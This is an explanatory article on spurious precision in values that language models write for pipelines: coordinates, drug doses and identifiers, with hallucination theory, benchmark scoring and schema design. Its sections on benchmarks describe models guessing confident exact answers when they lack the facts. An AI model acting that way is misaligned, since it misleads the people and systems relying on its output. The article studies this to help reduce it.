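# Spurious precision in coordinates, doses and identifiers written by language models

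## What spurious precision is

Spurious precision is exactness that the evidence behind a value does not support. Language models often write numbers with spurious precision. For example, a mapping program might request the position of a small town from a model, which returns a latitude and a longitude with six decimals each. Those coordinates are precise enough to identify a single paving stone, but the point is 14 km from the town. The program stores them anyway because they are in the expected format, and a delivery route that uses them may lead to the wrong place.

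The town is hypothetical, but the size of the error comes from a real test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) gave several OpenAI models the written descriptions of 43 land grants and compared their coordinates with mapped ones. The best model on a single attempt, o3, had a median error of 14.3 km. The answer format required seconds of arc to five decimal places, which is a resolution of about a third of a millimetre. Land described in old deeds full of vanished place names is harder to locate than a town, but models do badly on towns too. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models a city's name and one of its two coordinates and asked for the other. On average, the models came within a tenth of a degree 8.3% of the time.

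Someone who asks a chatbot where a town is can check the answer on a map, but nobody does this in a pipeline, which is a chain of programs where each program's output is the next one's input and no person reads each value. The programs pass values in fields, which are named slots in a structured record, such as "latitude" or "dose_mg". A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the type of each.

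### Accuracy, precision and decimal places

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. Precision, in statistics, is the closeness of repeated answers to one another, so answers can be precise without being accurate. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, to six decimal places. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation under 20 m in each direction, but their average was about 316 m north of the column. GPT-4o's answers varied much more, by about 150 m north to south, but their average was closer, at 214 m north of the column. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall despite being less precise, with a root-mean-square error, which counts both the scatter and the offset, of 268 m against Gemini's 317 m.

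A written number also has its own precision, the size of one step in its last digit. Spurious precision concerns this written kind. In a latitude with six decimals, that step is 11 cm, and neither model had information that precise about the column's location.

Spurious digits can appear without a language model. The true position that Abbasi and colleagues used, 47.265556 N, 11.394167 E, matches 47°15′56″ N, 11°23′39″ E to the last decimal. Somebody probably converted the position from whole seconds and kept six decimal places, although one second of latitude is about 31 m. This does not affect the result, because the models' offsets are several times larger.

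For latitude the conversion from decimal places to distance is nearly the same everywhere on Earth:

| Decimal places | Size of one step in latitude | Roughly what the step can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 km | large regions |
| 1 | 11 km | neighbouring towns |
| 2 | 1.1 km | villages |
| 3 | 111 m | streets |
| 4 | 11 m | large buildings |
| 5 | 1.1 m | trees |
| 6 | 0.11 m | paving stones |

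A degree of longitude matches these figures at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, to about 79 km at 45 degrees.

An error of 14 km is about 0.13 of a degree, so it justifies at most one decimal place. The first decimal has a step of 11 km, already a little finer than the error, and the second has a step of about 1 km, which is far too fine. The first decimal is still worth keeping, because rounding to a whole degree can move a point by another 56 km. In the small-town example, the last five of the six decimals are noise.

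Rounding a coordinate keeps extra digits from misleading a reader, but it does not bring the stored point closer to the town. This protection works poorly when programs exchange the number, because most software treats 37.2 and 37.200000 as equal, and a later program may add the zeros back.

### Measurements and identifiers

Coordinates and doses are measurements, or values on a scale, so an approximate value may be good enough. Whether an error matters depends on its size and on how the value will be used. An error of one kilometre in a coordinate is negligible for a weather forecast but serious for an ambulance crew.

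An identifier is a string that names one thing, such as a diagnosis code or an account number, and a nearly correct identifier is still wrong. In the diagnosis codes that American hospitals use for billing, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications and E10.9 for type 1, so a one-digit error can put the wrong disease on a record. Another slip might produce an identifier that does not exist in its registry. Many identifiers consist of digits and look like measurements. A quick test is whether the difference between two values means anything. A dose of 12 mg is 2 mg more than a dose of 10 mg, but the difference between two account numbers has no useful meaning.

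Error bars and averages help with uncertain measurements but not with identifiers. The closest equivalent to rounding is using a broader category, if the code system has one. For example, E11 covers type 2 diabetes in general. If a model has evidence only for that but writes the code for a particular complication, the code is more specific than the evidence supports. American billing rules generally require the full code, so the broader code may not be accepted even when it is all the evidence supports.

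A value is "valid but wrong" when it passes all format and existence checks but names or measures the wrong thing. For example, the record of a patient with type 2 diabetes might contain E10.9, a code for type 1, or a town might be listed with another town's latitude.

The distinction between measurements and identifiers matters because a mistake in an identifier can cause a measurement error of any size. Mioduski describes a non-LLM program that extracted "St. Paul" as the place name from "St. Paul's Parish" in a land grant. A gazetteer then matched the name to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km from the colonial parish. Allowing for small positional errors would not have caught this, since the coordinates were presumably correct for the town.

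### What a pipeline removes

Besides the number in an answer, people notice words like "roughly" or "I'm not certain", and they notice when a pin on a map is clearly in the wrong place. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as techwritebos, in *Why are OpenAI latitude and longitude values incorrect?*, plotted ChatGPT's coordinates for places in Boise, Idaho, on a map and found them accurate only to the first two or three decimal places. The blog Map Happenings plotted ChatGPT's coordinates for a street address and got a point in the middle of a freeway, about 3.3 miles away.

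Pipelines strip out these cues, often on purpose. When a program needs only a number, its designer tells the model to leave out any explanation. Mioduski also tested models with access to a geocoder, a service that turns an address or place name into coordinates, and instructed them to reply with six decimals and "No explanatory text". If a model hedges anyway, the parser (the code that extracts the values) keeps the digits and discards the hedge. The values then go through a type check. The schema in Mioduski's experiment described the latitude and longitude of each point only as a "number", so 512 would pass. A limit of 90 degrees either way would reject 512, but it would not catch a town placed 14 km from its true location.

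One grant in the same study is described as 400 acres on the south side of Blackwater Swamp. With the geocoder, o3 found two candidate points, one labelled only as Prince George County and the other as a road called Blackwater Drive. It averaged them and returned the result to six decimal places, without either label. Without the geocoder, o3 placed the grant about 21 km away and gave the position in degrees, minutes and seconds, to a tenth of a second. Anyone who saw both answers would know that the position was in doubt, but a pipeline normally receives only one, which gives no sign of that doubt.

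Ordinary software has the same weakness. In *Wrong yet Confident*, Padilla (2026) studied geocoders on 24,501 delivery points in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. He converted each known point into an address, converted the address back into a point, and measured the distance between the two. In 30 cases the distance exceeded 10 km, yet the geocoder returned its strongest match-quality label and no error message every time. Padilla points out that the calling program therefore receives no indication that the answer is wrong.

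### The Kansas farm

The best-known case is older than today's chatbots. The company MaxMind maintains a database that matches IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, to physical locations. Some IP addresses can be traced to a particular house and others only to a country, but every entry needed a latitude and longitude. According to The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, MaxMind gave addresses known only to be in the United States a default point near the middle of the country. The true centre is an awkward 39.8333333, -98.585522 in decimals, and MaxMind used 38.0000, -97.0000 instead.

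The point 38.0000, -97.0000 is about 245 km from the centre, which hardly matters when it stands for a whole country. MaxMind used it to mean that an IP address was in the United States and that nothing more was known about its location. But the point is also in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas. Kashmir Hill investigated the case for the news site Fusion, and Pixel Envy's *An IP Mapping Glitch Turned a Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* quotes the main figures: about 5,000 companies relied on MaxMind's data, and over 14 years the default came to cover more than 600 million IP addresses.

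People using those services mistook the default for a precise address, according to The Map Room's *A Geolocation Glitch Creates a ‘Technological Horror Story’* (2016). When one of the 600 million IP addresses was linked to a fraud or a suicide threat, they traced it to the farm. FBI agents, tax collectors and ambulances came, according to Business Insider's *This company made a decision in 2002 that's making life miserable*, and strangers went through the barn. The local sheriff eventually put a sign on the driveway.

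MaxMind responded by moving the default to the middle of a Kansas lake. Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm* reports that the visits continued. Months after Hill's article, the lawyer for a couple living at the farm said the sheriff's office had been there about a month earlier. Correcting a database does not correct the copies its customers already have. The new default no longer points to the farm, but a bare pair of coordinates still looks like a place someone could drive to.

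Default points of this kind are still in use. The geocoder in Mioduski's study returned 37.4315734, -78.6568942, with the label "Virginia, USA", when o3 queried it for "Halloway Swamp, Virginia". Seven decimal places of latitude specify a position to about a centimetre, but these coordinates represented an entire state, which a program could detect only by reading the label.

### Four terms for error rates

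Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a system attaches 90% confidence to a large number of values and 90% of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Google's geocoder labels its most precise matches "ROOFTOP", and in Padilla's data those results passed the round-trip test only 50.6% of the time. The label doesn't state a percentage, but few engineers would take it to mean that a match is right about half the time. Calibration always depends on the set of cases, and the label may well be more trustworthy outside Puerto Rico, because the big geocoders were built around mainland American addresses and Puerto Rico's often follow other conventions.

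The coverage of an interval is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated range. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues drew a 95% ellipse around each model's answers for the column in Innsbruck. Gemini's ellipse extended at most 45 m from its centre, which was 316 m from the column, so the column lay far outside it. GPT-4o's ellipse was about eight times as long and contained the column. Each ellipse describes where the model's next answer is likely to fall, not where the column is. One monument is not enough to establish a coverage rate, which requires many places with known positions.

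The acceptance rate is the share of fields that a pipeline passes on without human review. Some papers also call this "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted fields. In Padilla's data, for example, Google's geocoder found a street address for 13,221 of the 24,501 delivery points. A pipeline that accepted all of those and sent the rest to a person would have an acceptance rate of 54%. Of the accepted points, 10.0% were more than 2 km off on the round trip, so with a tolerance of 2 km the selective risk is 10%. Dividing the same failures by all 24,501 points gives a lower figure, 5.4%, but includes thousands of points that the pipeline never accepted. The two rates have to be reported together, because a pipeline that accepts nothing has no errors among its accepted fields.

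## Why language models write exact values they do not know

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers split numbers differently. Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's 2025 open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which a one-digit tokeniser splits into single digits and a multi-digit one splits into 271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. Two Claude models probably also group digits in threes from the left, because *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that their token counts rose at a number's first, fourth and seventh digits,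 and so on.

### How a model writes a latitude

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a number that spans several tokens is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates how likely a model is to answer 23 by multiplying the probability of a 2 by the probability of a 3 once the 2 is in place.

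Suppose that a model with one-digit tokens has to give a small town's latitude to six decimals. What it learned in training amounts to a bell curve centred on 48.35 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, or about 5.5 km. If its digit probabilities match that knowledge, they look like this when it writes 48.353816:

| Digit written | Size of one step | Probability of the digit, given the earlier ones |
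|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,110 km | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 111 km | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 11 km | 68% |
| 5 | 1.1 km | 12% |
| 3 | 111 m | 10% |
| 8 | 11 m | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1 m | 10% |
| 6 | 0.11 m | 10% |

A random draw from ten digits would also give each of the last four digits a 10% chance, so they carry no information about the town, and the 5 before them carries very little. A reader can't tell this from the printed number. The model had about an eight-in-a-million chance of writing exactly 48.353816, but it had to write something, and thousands of other strings were about as likely.

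If the software always takes the most probable token, tiny differences in probability decide the last digits, which usually come out the same on every run. Those differences can come from patterns in the training text that have nothing to do with the town. For example, small leading digits are more common than large ones in many real-world datasets, and *Benford's Curse* traces some numerical errors to this kind of imbalance.

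The example also understates the problem, because its probabilities match what the model learned. Real models can assign high probability to wrong digits, as when Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for the column in Innsbruck clustered tightly in the wrong place.

A model could stop at 48.3, because it also assigns a probability to ending the number there. An instruction to give six decimals makes that unlikely, and most coordinates in training text presumably have several decimals anyway. Software can also prevent the model from stopping early. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes a design that permits only digit tokens and ends the number after a fixed count. The design is meant to train a model to treat a rounded value as the whole set of values it could stand for. But any system with a fixed number of digits will fill all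 of them, whether or not the model has information about each one.

### Facts without a pattern

In the latitude example, the model had no basis for the last four digits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied questions where the model has no basis for any part of the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

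Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training to make it more helpful and truthful. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text. If a date usually follows the words "was born on", a model that matches the text well will usually write a date there, even for a person it has never come across. Spelling has patterns that a model can apply to new cases, but there is no pattern that would let it work out a person's birthday from their name.

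Kalai and colleagues treated the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. No classifier can tell the right date from the wrong ones for a person absent from the training text, so the model must make errors when writing too.

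It remains to estimate how often such people come up. Alan Turing found a way to do this from the sample alone: the share of examples that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. This leads to a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, W is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur.

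The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Each correct answer is a random pick from the possible answers, independent of all the others.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text has no errors, though it may include "I don't know".
- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training.

Real text contains errors and expresses the same fact in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. The bound is useful only if δ is small. They argue that pretraining tends to make it small, citing GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

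Suppose a training set has 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20 million concern people who appear only once. Then s is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated model would get no more than 20.1% wrong. With only a million examples and the same 20%, the lower bound falls below 8%. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore accurate only for large training sets.

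The errors behind the 20% come from people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The birthdays that appeared once only indicate how often such people come up, and a model may have memorised every one of those birthdays.

Many identifiers fit these assumptions better than birthdays do. A bank account number doesn't follow from its holder's name, and a ten-digit number has almost ten billion wrong alternatives, so the 2/W term is negligible. Most account numbers appear in very few public documents, if any. Diagnosis codes fit less well, because they appear in public registries and many documents, and related codes begin with the same characters. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once.

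Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these tend to appear more than once in training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The same weakness may affect codes, and the frequency of a medical concept is only a weak guide to whether models invent its code.

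Coordinates are partly predictable. A town's region determines the first digits of its latitude, but the last digits are as arbitrary as a person's birthday. The theory helps to explain why the last digits are wrong, but it can't predict how far the coordinates will be from the town, because it treats an error of 10 m the same as one of 1,000 km.

### Tests of the bound and ways around it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In simple models that predict each word from the one before it, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%. They also trained small neural language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one of these models less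 calibrated and cut its false statements by about 40%, which is consistent with the δ term. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. These results support the general relationship, but the models are far smaller than current ones.

The theory has had gaps too. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative when the training set is very large compared with the number of unseen facts, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over those facts. In another line of theory, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a setting in which an algorithm that learns only from examples can eventually stop making errors, for a broad class of languages. But that algorithm may write any correct string, whereas a pipeline needs one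 particular customer's account number.

The most practical way for a model to avoid inventing values is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that makes no errors of this kind because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their bound doesn't rule this out, because the program doesn't imitate ordinary text and so is badly calibrated in their sense. Post-training can make a language model behave more like this program.

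Declining to answer prevents some false answers but leaves gaps in the output. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions, which would leave many empty fields in a pipeline.

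A model can also look the fact up instead of relying on memory, which reduces errors. But when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or decline to answer, and its training may favour guessing.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025), which gives this example, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. It argues that developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. The same scoring favours exact answers, because "sometime in autumn" usually can't earn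 the point that "30 September" could.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by right answers alone puts o4-mini first. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini first, with −4 points per 100 questions against −51 for o4-mini.

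Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy in 2026 on four models, including GPT-5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

They also ran the test with the scoring rules written into each question. The models declined more often when the penalty for an error was larger. But with a penalty of three or nine points, all four models still scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question. Warning a model in the prompt about a large penalty for errors therefore helps, but it isn't enough to stop the model from guessing.

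### How much current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The questions require short, exact answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

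The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly or declined to answer. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, rather than the share of all answers that are wrong.

Current models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

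Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model.

For a pipeline, the share of given answers that are wrong, or selective risk, matters more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and Opus about 65% right and 17% wrong. If a pipeline entered every answer into the database and sent the declined questions to a person, its selective risk would be about 7% with Carbon and 21% with Opus, ignoring partly correct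 answers.

Some scoreboards now discourage guessing. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under those weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest can expect to raise its score by guessing at one more only if the guess has more than a 56% chance of being right.

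### Required fields and schemas

AA-Omniscience lets a model decline to answer, but many pipelines don't. If a schema requires the latitude to be a number, the model can't omit it or write "I don't know" without making the record invalid, so a model that would otherwise have declined has to produce digits.

Some systems enforce an output schema while the model is writing. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the rest to total 100%. Suppose that a model asked for a town's latitude would, without this constraint, begin its answer with "unknown" 70% of the time and with a digit 30% of the time, including 24% for the digit 4. In a field that accepts only numbers, the software removes "unknown", and the probability of a 4 rises to 80%. The model has no more information about the town, but the record now contains a latitude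 and doesn't show that "unknown" was the more likely answer.

This method guarantees the form of a value, such as a latitude with six decimals, but not its accuracy, because the software checks tokens against the schema and not against a map. For identifiers, a schema can also list every valid code, which prevents invented ones. But if the model was going to write a code that doesn't exist, the software will make it write one that does, perhaps one that starts with the same characters. The result may be valid but wrong, which is harder to detect than a code missing from the registry.

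Allowing an empty value gives the model a way to decline, though DeepSeek-V3 was allowed to decline the birthday question and still gave three dates. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions because it could decline most of those it would have missed. If every question had required an answer, up to 41% of its answers could have been wrong, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 5.5, so Gemini, the more cautious model, might have been the worse choice.

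## Specifying the tolerance, unit and source of each field

Before choosing a model or writing a prompt, the designer of a pipeline has to decide what each field may contain and where its value will come from. An invented example shows what these decisions involve. A hospital sends a home-nursing service this note:

> Ada Finch, born 3 May 1951, patient number 0417093. 12 Mill Lane, Ashby. Deep vein thrombosis, left leg. Weight 82 kg. Enoxaparin 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, nurse to inject at home.

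The pipeline uses a language model to turn the note into a home-visit order with four fields. The nurse's route planner needs the coordinates of the address. The pharmacy needs the dose of enoxaparin, a drug that stops blood clots from growing. The medical record needs the patient number and a diagnosis code from SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms. The code for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, is 128053003.

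### Source, tolerance, cost and check

Only the patient number appears in the note in the form the order needs, so the pipeline should copy it. The note gives the diagnosis in words, so the pipeline should copy the words and look up the code. It should look up the coordinates in a geocoder. A program can calculate the dose by multiplying two numbers in the note: 1 mg/kg × 82 kg = 82 mg.

Estimating is the last resort and is appropriate only for measurements. If the note described the house as a farm two miles north of Ashby, someone could still estimate its position to within about a mile.

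The acceptable error depends on the system that receives the value. In *Using large language models to address the bottleneck of georeferencing*, Xie, Park and colleagues compared models' coordinates for 5,000 plant specimens with known ones. GPT-4o's median error was 9.7 km, after they dropped the worst 5% of results. They judged this accurate enough for many ecological studies, which often use maps with a resolution of 10 km or coarser. The same coordinates would be useless to a nurse looking for an address. A median is also a poor figure to compare with a tolerance, because half of the errors are larger. A specification should give both a limit and the share of values that must fall within it, such as 50 m for 99% of addresses.

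The designer should compare the consequences of a wrong value with those of an empty one. An empty dose field delays the order until someone phones the hospital. A dose that is far too high can cause serious bleeding, and nobody may notice the mistake until the patient bleeds.

A check is independent only if it uses information that was not used to produce the value. Multiplying 1 by 82 again would not reveal that the model had misread the weight, but comparing the weight with the last one on file might.

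| Field | Source | Acceptable error | Cost of a wrong value | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Look up the copied address | 50 m | The nurse arrives late or not at all | Compare with a second geocoder |
| Dose | Compute from the copied weight and mg/kg | 5% | Bleeding if too high, a growing clot if too low | Compare the weight with the last one on file |
| Diagnosis code | Look up the copied diagnosis | None | The wrong disease on the medical record | Compare the code's official name with the note |
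| Patient number | Copy | None | Another patient gets the order | Match the name and date of birth in the patient registry |

The limits of 50 m and 5% are only illustrations. In a real service, the nurses and a pharmacist would have to set them.

A schema can include these tolerances. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract data from PDF files, using schemas that name a test for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by a small margin (0.1% by default), and free text only has to have the same meaning. For one type of document, 90% of the models' outputs were valid under the schema, but the pass rate on the field tests was only 12.5%.

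### How field errors add up

If each field is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, a record with four fields is entirely correct about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and a record with 20 fields about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). For 98% of 20-field records to be entirely correct, each field would have to be correct about 99.9% of the time.

Errors in different fields often aren't independent. A misread address makes both the latitude and the longitude wrong, and a blurred scan can spoil every field. For the same field accuracy, clustered errors leave more records fully correct but put more errors in each bad record. If 98% of fields are correct and each record has 20 fields, the share of fully correct records could be as low as 60%, if no two errors fall in the same record, or as high as 98%, if every field in each bad record is wrong. The designer therefore has to count correct records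 as well as correct fields.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts values from a patient note and passes them to a medical calculator. The system extracted 97.47% of the values correctly, but only 86.73% of its 1,100 final answers were right. The calculators need about six values each on average, so if extraction errors were independent, about 14% of cases would have contained a wrong value. Extraction errors caused 80 of the wrong answers, or 7% of cases. Presumably some wrong values occurred in the same case and others did not change the answer. The other 66 wrong answers came from faults in the calculators, which a language model had written.

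### What a bare number leaves out

A designer in a hurry might write the order's fields like this and make all of them mandatory:

```json
{
  "latitude":       { "type": "number" },
  "longitude":      { "type": "number" },
  "dose":           { "type": "number" },
  "diagnosis_code": { "type": "integer" },
  "patient_number": { "type": "integer" }
}
```

The identifiers are typed as numbers but should be strings, even if they contain only digits. As an integer, patient number 0417093 loses its leading zero. SNOMED CT codes can have up to 18 digits, but many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is exact only to about 16 digits.

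The dose has no unit. A missing unit caused confusion at GBIF, a network that publishes biological records, where one record had a "coordinateAccuracy" of 10.0. The person who reported the problem in GBIF's *Issue 15632* had assumed the unit was degrees, which would have meant an error of about 1,000 km, but the original database gave the error as 10 m. A field name such as "uncertainty_m" or a separate field for the unit prevents this mistake.

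A separate unit field can use codes from the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), which are meant for computers. According to UCUM, older standards contained conflicts, such as "cd" for both the candela, a unit of light, and a hundredth of a day. UCUM defines each unit as a number multiplied by powers of a few base units, so a program can work out that mg/kg times kg gives mg and reject a dose in millilitres. HL7, which publishes standards for health data, notes in its entry for UCUM that the codes are case-sensitive. The code "mg" means a milligram, and "Mg" means a megagram, or tonne.

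Unit codes designed for computers are not always suitable for people to read. UCUM's code for a microgram is "ug", but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends "mcg" because people misread "µg" as "mg". ISMP Canada's *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations* describes the result as a thousandfold overdose. The pipeline should store "ug" and display "mcg".

### Recording precision and uncertainty

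Scientists often use a trailing zero to show precision, so 8.0 implies a measurement to the nearest tenth. In a dose, the same zero is dangerous. ISMP (2024) warns that people who miss the decimal point read 1.0 mg as 10 mg and .5 mg as 5 mg. It advises leaving out trailing zeros, always writing a zero before the decimal point, and putting a space between the number and the unit. These rules also apply to electronic prescriptions and pharmacy screens.

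Software can add a trailing zero that no one asked for. If the pharmacy rounds Ada Finch's dose to an 80 mg syringe and a Python program stores 80 as a floating-point number, the program prints "80.0", which a nurse could misread as 800.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, bans trailing zeros in medication orders. Its *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List* allows them only where they show the precision of a value, such as a laboratory result. The number of digits is therefore an unreliable record of precision in doses, as it is in coordinates.

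Museums had a similar problem when they turned the place descriptions on old specimen labels into coordinates. In *Georeferencing Best Practices*, Chapman and Wieczorek (2020) note that software that keeps five decimal places turns 3°20′ into 3.33333. The added digits are spurious, like those in the Innsbruck column's position. Chapman and Wieczorek recommend recording the precision explicitly.

They also recommend recording the uncertainty, which is a different quantity. The point-radius method describes a location with a point and the radius of a circle that contains every place the description could mean. "Two miles north of Ashby" might become a point with a radius of one mile. MaxMind's default point in Kansas would have been much harder to mistake for the location of a farmhouse if it had come with a radius of more than 2,000 km.

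Darwin Core, a standard vocabulary for biological records, stores this radius in a field called coordinateUncertaintyInMeters. According to the Darwin Core Maintenance Group's *Darwin Core Quick Reference Guide*, users should leave the field empty if they can't estimate the uncertainty, and zero is not a valid value. If nobody recorded the actual uncertainty of a GPS reading taken in good conditions, the value should be at least 30 m, or at least 100 m if the reading dates from before May 2000. Separate fields hold the precision of the coordinates, the coordinates as originally written, and the maps or other sources used to determine the location.

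Chapman and Wieczorek argue for keeping the original description because poor coordinates can replace it and make the information impossible to recover. They conclude, "To georeference poorly is worse than not to georeference at all."

### A format with room for doubt

The same ideas lead to a better schema for the home-visit order:

```json
{
  "position": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
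      "source_text":   { "type": ["string", "null"] },
      "status":        { "enum": ["found", "estimated", "unknown"] },
      "latitude_deg":  { "type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": -90, "maximum": 90 },
      "longitude_deg": { "type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": -180, "maximum": 180 },
      "uncertainty_m": { "type": ["number", "null"], "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["source_text", "status", "latitude_deg", "longitude_deg", "uncertainty_m"]
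  },
  "dose": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "source_text": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
      "status":      { "enum": ["found", "estimated", "unknown"] },
      "value":       { "type": ["number", "null"], "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "unit":        { "enum": ["mg", null] },
      "uncertainty": { "type": ["number", "null"], "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["source_text", "status", "value", "unit", "uncertainty"]
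  },
  "patient_number": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "source_text": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
      "status":      { "enum": ["found", "unknown"] },
      "value":       { "type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^[0-9]{7}$" }
    },
    "required": ["source_text", "status", "value"]
  }
}
```

The diagnosis code would have the same three parts as the patient number. Neither identifier can be marked "estimated", because an estimated identifier is useless. The model copies the passages from the note, and programs add the coordinates, the code and the dose. If the model must choose among several codes, it can return a short label such as "B", which a program then replaces with the code.

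Most of the values may be null, JSON's way of writing "no value", but every key is mandatory. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that a language model helped to extract from articles on a metal-coating process, shows why. When the model left out a field, the output alone did not show whether the article lacked the information or the model had missed it. An explicit null at least shows that the model did not skip the field.

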